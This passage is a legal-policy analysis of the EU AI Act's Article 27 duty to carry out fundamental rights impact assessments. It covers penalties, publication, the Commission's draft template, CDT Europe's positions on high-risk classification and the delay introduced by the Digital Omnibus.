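Article 27 itself does not require deployers to publish their FRIA. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems under Articles 26 and 49, and they may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. According to Amnesty's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis with EDRi, ECNL, Access Now and other groups, these authorities and organisations acting on their behalf must enter summaries of both their FRIA and their DPIA. Police, migration, asylum and border authorities enter less information, in a non-public section.

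An applicant to the ministry could therefore look up a summary of the FRIA, but a customer refused a loan by the bank could not, because private deployers do not have to register. Nor could an applicant to the private hospital, unless the hospital was acting for a public authority. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work, and the authority must obtain them from the deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the bank could get the FRIA this way, but the customer would have no such right under Article 77.

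### Penalties

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists. The list, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, includes deployers' obligations under Article 26 and their transparency obligations under Article 50, but not Article 27. Law-firm summaries tend to treat deployers' duties as a single group, which makes the article seem broader than it is. For example, a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places breaches by deployers of high-risk systems under Article 99(4).

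National law therefore normally sets the penalty for a missing FRIA. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and since the Digital Omnibus it has expressly covered "any infringement" of the Act and allowed for administrative fines. A bank that skips its FRIA could face a heavy fine in one country and a warning in another. Each state also decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined, which matters because public bodies are the main group that must carry out FRIAs.

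Other provisions may still lead to larger fines:

- A public authority without an FRIA cannot enter the required summary in the database. Since registration is an Article 26 duty, the authority might be liable under Article 99(4) for that failure, if national law allows fines on public authorities.
- A deployer that gives false or incomplete information when an authority requests it risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.
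- The AI Office can impose fines at the Article 99(4) level for breaches of any applicable provision, including Article 27. But it supervises only certain systems, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model or integrated into very large online platforms, and it can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same company group. A ministry, hospital or bank that buys its system from someone else falls outside this power.

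Under the GDPR, a company that fails to carry out a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, while the AI Act sets no amount for a missing FRIA.

### Criticism of the final text

The joint analysis that Amnesty published in April 2024 credited the coalition with persuading the EU institutions to require FRIAs, but expressed doubt that the final version would prevent violations. Its main objection was that deployers must list risks but have no explicit duty to assess whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law, or to prevent them where possible. The analysis does not name CDT Europe among its contributors.

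This is a fair reading of Article 27, but other rules partly fill the gap. Using a discriminatory recruitment tool is unlawful whether or not the FRIA discusses it. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to fundamental rights. If the ministry's own FRIA described a serious risk of this kind, the ministry would find it hard to claim ignorance later. Unlike a missing FRIA, a failure to suspend comes under Article 99(4). However, these rules together give deployers a reason to write superficial FRIAs, because a careful assessment is more likely to reveal risks that would require them to stop using the system.

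Amnesty and its partners also criticised the lack of compulsory consultation and the rules for police and migration authorities. Recital 96 suggests only that deployers "could" involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society. The public cannot read the FRIAs of police and migration authorities, although the risks there are arguably the greatest. Some uses need no FRIA, because the Act does not apply to AI used solely for national security and its list of high-risk systems omits tools that forecast migration. The border agency in Lawrence-Archer's example, which predicts the routes of migrant boats without using personal data, would therefore not have to carry out a DPIA or an FRIA.

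### The case for a limited duty

Gill-Pedro connects the focus on public bodies with the principle that states are the primary bearers of human rights duties. This explains why the ministry must do more than the retailer, but not why Article 27 covers some private companies and not others. Gill-Pedro suggests that Article 27 covers credit and insurance because a wrong decision can seriously affect a person's life, but so can a wrong decision about a job.

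A better argument for keeping an FRIA short is that providers must already identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights in their risk-management systems and pass the information on with the instructions for use. Gill-Pedro calls this an implicit FRIA. If providers do it well, a deployer can concentrate on what is particular to its own setting, and six short elements may be enough. But Gill-Pedro doubts that AI companies have the expertise or the commercial incentive to look hard for such risks, and a brief FRIA based on a weak provider assessment would repeat its omissions.

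### May public authorities assess more than Article 27 requires?

Gill-Pedro's main argument is that Article 27 sets a minimum for public authorities, which may assess more than it requires or decide not to use a system at all. For providers' obligations, the Act sets both a minimum and a maximum, because separate national requirements for AI products would obstruct the EU's internal market. But the Act does not oblige authorities to use AI, and an authority that is free to refuse a system should also be free to investigate it more thoroughly before accepting it.

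One obstacle is recital 1, which states that the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless the Act explicitly allows them to. Gill-Pedro answers with an analogy to *Keck*, a 1993 case on the free movement of goods. The EU's Court of Justice distinguished rules about a product itself, such as its ingredients, from rules about how traders sell it, such as shop opening hours. Rules about selling generally fall outside free-movement law if they affect domestic and imported products equally. Gill-Pedro places an authority's decision about using AI in the same category. Such a decision reduces a provider's sales, but providers have no right to have authorities buy their systems, just as Swedish meat producers cannot object when a university restaurant serves more vegetarian food.

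On this view, a council could assess an AI spam filter because it might hide emails sent by people who are suicidal or mentally ill, even though Article 27 does not require an assessment. A planning authority could extend its FRIA to the effects on businesses, although the article concerns only natural persons. Gill-Pedro accepts that an authority may not discriminate against foreign systems, and that the analogy might fail if authorities coordinated their decisions in a way that divided the market. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

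The argument is convincing for an authority deciding about its own work. Recital 96 supports it, since the word "could" invites deployers to consult more widely than the article requires. But an authority short of money or staff is unlikely to volunteer for extra work, and Gill-Pedro acknowledges that FRIAs will protect people only if authorities take them seriously.

The analogy gives less support to a national law forcing private companies to write FRIAs, because such a law would look much more like the restriction on use that recital 1 rules out. Separately, Article 2(11), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states adopt laws more favourable to workers where employers use AI. A member state could probably use this power to make the clothing retailer assess a system that monitors its staff. It is less certain that it would cover the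 CV tool, since job applicants are not yet the retailer's workers.

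## What has CDT Europe said about putting Article 27 into practice?

In 2026 CDT Europe argued for a wider reading of several high-risk categories, which determine whether a deployer needs an FRIA. It also contributed to an FRIA model led by ECNL, and its deputy director became co-chair of a forum that advises on the Act. The template that deployers will have to complete is still a draft, and the FRIA duty starts on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

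### The draft template

The European Commission published the draft template on 16 November 2026. The AI Office wrote it with input from FRA, and its questions follow the six elements in Article 27(1). A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must make an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission will turn the finished template into an online form on its information platform for the Act.

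The Commission expects deployers to use the template both to prepare the assessment and to report it, so the wording of the questions matters a great deal. A ministry with little experience will probably answer each question and do no more, and the market surveillance authority will see only those answers. But the AI Office has limited power to ask for more than the law requires. Article 27(5) requires it to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". If Gill-Pedro is right that the six elements are exhaustive, the AI Office could hardly make deployers explain why they need the system or whether they considered doing without AI. It could still include these as optional questions.

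The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems. They had eighteen days to volunteer, until 4 December, and the AI Office may choose among them to balance sectors, sizes and member states. The test should show whether a town council can complete the form and where it has trouble. It is less likely to reveal risks that deployers overlook, because the people affected by a system often notice those first.

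FRA's December 2025 study found that many providers and deployers did not know how to assess risks to rights, which gives reason to worry that they may overlook some. The agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Interviews cannot establish how common the problem is. These interviews also did not cover credit scoring or life and health insurance, the uses for which even companies that provide no public service need an FRIA, so the study offers the AI Office little help with banks and insurers.

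The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), had asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and to issue separate guidance on how to conduct an FRIA. The Commission has partly met both requests, although it opened the consultation only once the AI Office had a draft. ENNHRI also wanted the people who carry out FRIAs to have expertise in fundamental rights or to seek help from someone who does, which a questionnaire cannot provide.

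### Which systems will need an FRIA?

An FRIA is required only for high-risk systems, and the Commission has been writing guidelines on how to decide which systems are high-risk. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to suggest changes to the draft, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, summarises CDT Europe's response in *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The response concerned classification, but much of it is directly relevant to Article 27.

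CDT Europe argued that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet a condition for exemption. It objected to examples in the draft that suggested human oversight could take a system out of the high-risk category, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when the final decision is formally theirs.

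If the Commission kept those examples, a deployer with a human reviewer could owe no FRIA and so never have to explain what the reviewer does, even though a FRIA has to describe human oversight. The point about automation bias also applies to the template. A ministry can truthfully write that a trained officer makes the final decision, but this reveals very little. It would be more useful to know how many applications the officer handles in an hour and how often officers overruled the system during trials.

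CDT Europe also opposed excluding systems that use linear or logistic regression. In credit scoring, logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a borrower, such as income and missed payments, and converts the total into a probability of default. Under the exclusion, a bank using such a model would not need to carry out an FRIA, even though Article 27 specifically requires one from every deployer of a credit scoring system.

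CDT Europe's argument against treating these models more leniently is the stronger one. A model that is easy to read can still penalise people for living in a poor district, and a refused borrower suffers the same harm however simple the calculation. Leniency has some merit, because a bank can read each weight and lenders have long experience with these models.

Some of its other proposals would mainly affect public bodies. CDT Europe wanted wider coverage of systems used in migration management and biometric categorisation, and it wanted tax credits to count as essential public assistance where they affect access to social support. It also argued that formative assessments, which guide teaching during a course, can influence pupils' learning as much as summative assessments, which grade them at the end. This last point is more debatable, because an app that picks a pupil's next maths exercise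 can correct a mistake the next day, while a system that moves the pupil to a slower class may do lasting harm. CDT Europe warned against reading Annex III too broadly or too narrowly, and distinguishing assessments by their consequences would fit that advice.

CDT Europe asked for clarity on when a deployer becomes a provider. A council might use a general-purpose chatbot to sort benefit claims, a use its developer never intended. The council could then have to take on the provider's duties, and it would have no provider's assessment of that use to draw on for its FRIA.

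### CDT Europe's part in the ECNL model and the Advisory Forum

Civil-society groups have developed their own ways of conducting an FRIA. The Spanish consumer federation CECU describes several in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*. It lists CDT Europe, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, the equality bodies' network Equinet and others as having drafted or given input to a model led by ECNL. CECU does not say which organisations drafted the model and which only gave input, so the model's choices are not good evidence of CDT Europe's own views.

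The work probably contributed to *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide divides an FRIA into five phases and is mainly for public authorities. ECNL credits AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi with much of the questionnaire and thanks "numerous civil society colleagues" without naming CDT Europe.

CDT Europe gained a more formal role on the day the Commission published the template. The AI Act Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice on the law, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera as one of its two co-chairs for the next two years. She is CDT Europe's deputy director and co-wrote its 2024 explainer. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, she represents non-commercial views, while Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata represents commercial ones.

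This gives CDT Europe access to the people implementing the Act, but the forum can only advise. Members discussed two possible work streams at the meeting, AI companions and AI agents. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint civil-society paper from June, had complained that the Commission did not make proper use of the forum when it prepared its amendments to the Act.

### Participation

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, and the competing models differ most on consultation. CECU wants affected people and their representatives to take part from the design or procurement stage, with enough power to halt a deployment. It describes five levels of participation, from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them. CECU says the Catalan data protection authority's model gives no specific guidance on public participation. HUDERIA,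 the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provides for stakeholder engagement, but its tools for this are still in development.

The argument for involving people early is strong. Before a ministry buys its CV tool, a disability group can still persuade it to choose another product or none. Once the ministry has signed a contract and trained its staff, the group can realistically hope for only adjustments to the tool.

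A power to stop deployment is harder to justify. Someone would have to decide who represents several thousand job applicants, and a minister who answers to parliament may reasonably refuse to let an advisory panel decide whether a system is deployed. CECU cites SyRI, a Dutch welfare fraud detection system that was incompatible with the right to privacy. The case shows how badly an authority can misjudge a system, but not that a panel would have stopped SyRI.

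CECU's comparison also shows a weakness in the evidence for participatory assessment, which CECU favours. The pilot studies that support it took place under good conditions, with expert facilitators. Where organisations had less supervision, as with some DPIAs and the risk reports of large platforms, they tended to fill in closed questionnaires with little reflection. A short-staffed council is more likely to do the same than to run an assessment like those in the pilots.

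### Rating the risks

Article 27 requires deployers to identify specific risks of harm but does not set a method for rating them. Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, proposed elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). In May 2026 the Commission's research department published a method by Mantelero for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026). The method is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without using numeric scores or averaging across rights.

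The ban on averaging prevents low scores from hiding a high one. Suppose the ministry scored its CV tool from 1 to 4 and gave privacy, data protection and free expression a 1 each, but non-discrimination a 4. The average would be a reassuring 1.75, even though the tool may put many mothers at a disadvantage. Protecting applicants' privacy well doesn't help a mother whom the tool unfairly ranks last, so the ministry has to deal with the discrimination separately.

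When risks are rated by level rather than by number, two officials could still rate the same risk differently, and a ministry that wants the tool has a reason to prefer the lower rating. The ECNL-led model addresses this by requiring a multidisciplinary group to document its reasons for every risk level and mitigation measure. Outsiders can then challenge the reasoning if they can see it.

The Catalan authority has turned its approach into a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). This helps small deployers that cannot afford consultants. It could also make it easier to click through an assessment without thinking, so the written reasons matter more than the rating.

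### Deciding not to deploy, and publishing the result

The final Act omits Parliament's rule against using a system without a mitigation plan, and a template cannot restore it. The models are instead designed to let the assessment influence whether a system is deployed. HUDERIA includes an option to stop. The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute says that an FRIA must inform the decision to deploy, "not merely justify" it afterwards. ENNHRI wants the Commission to make clear that the main purpose of FRIAs is to prevent violations, and CECU wants deployers to consider alternatives that do not use automation. All of this depends on timing, because an FRIA that a ministry begins after signing the contract is unlikely to stop deployment, even if it is done before first use, as the law requires.

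CECU asks for the full FRIA to be published where possible and for national registers of algorithms to complement the EU database. ENNHRI calls for meaningful transparency and an effective remedy. Under the Act, only public authorities and those acting for them must publish anything, and they need to publish only a summary. In September 2023, CDT Europe signed the letter calling for public findings. Deployers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as trade secrets or the signals used to detect fraud, but a ministry can withhold those and still publish which groups it thinks the system could harm and what it plans to do about it.

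### Why the duty now starts in December 2027

The Act originally required FRIAs from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems. According to its recitals, the main reasons were delays in technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and procedures needed to enforce the rules. Lawmakers argued that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs significantly.

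The first reason has little to do with FRIAs, since the standards are meant to help providers build compliant systems. The second is more relevant, because a deployer has to notify an authority. Deployers also depend on information from providers, whose own duties start on the same day. The AI Office published its draft template three and a half months after FRIAs were originally due to begin, so on the old timetable deployers would have had to submit a form that did not exist. Some delay had become hard to avoid, though the Commission was partly responsible.

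EDRi and eight co-signatories, including Amnesty International and ECNL but not CDT Europe, replied that the Commission should have provided guidance, money for the authorities and a clear timetable instead of reopening the law. They also warned that the delay encourages providers to put systems on the market before the new deadline to benefit from the transitional rule for older systems. For FRIAs, this incentive is strongest where the customers are private, such as banks and insurers, because systems intended for public authorities benefit from the rule only until August 2030.

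Others thought the Omnibus did too little. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and have only given Brussels more time. The Commission denies that it is deregulating. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November that simplification did not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections", as reported by Duball (2026) in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

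### What the Omnibus changed in Article 27

The Omnibus did not change the scope of Article 27 or the six elements. It replaced only paragraph 4, on reusing material from a DPIA, and paragraph 5, which now requires the template to allow for this reuse where relevant. According to EDRi, industry had pushed to remove or replace FRIAs, so their survival was a success for civil society.

EDRi still fears that deployers will declare that the DPIA covers everything and never carry out a proper FRIA. The text doesn't entitle them to do this, but whether they succeed will depend on the template. If the template has a separate question for each of the six elements, and deployers have to say which passage of the DPIA answers it, gaps will be easy to spot. A single box for a reference to the whole DPIA would make it easier to avoid a proper FRIA.

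The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form on the Catalan website DPD en xarxa, goes beyond the six elements with sections on necessity, proportionality and the opinion of the people whose data the organisation processes. But it opens with a description of the project "in relation to data processing", so an assessor may pay less attention to harms that do not come from personal data, such as those in Lawrence-Archer's example of the migrant boats.

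The amendments also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a provider was right to declare an Annex III system not to be high-risk, and so to release its deployers from the FRIA. The provider must still register the system, because lawmakers rejected the Commission's proposal to drop this requirement, but it no longer has to state its reasons in the public database or list the countries where it sells the system. The Commission's guidelines on the exemption, and CDT Europe's attempt to tighten them, therefore matter more than under the original Act.
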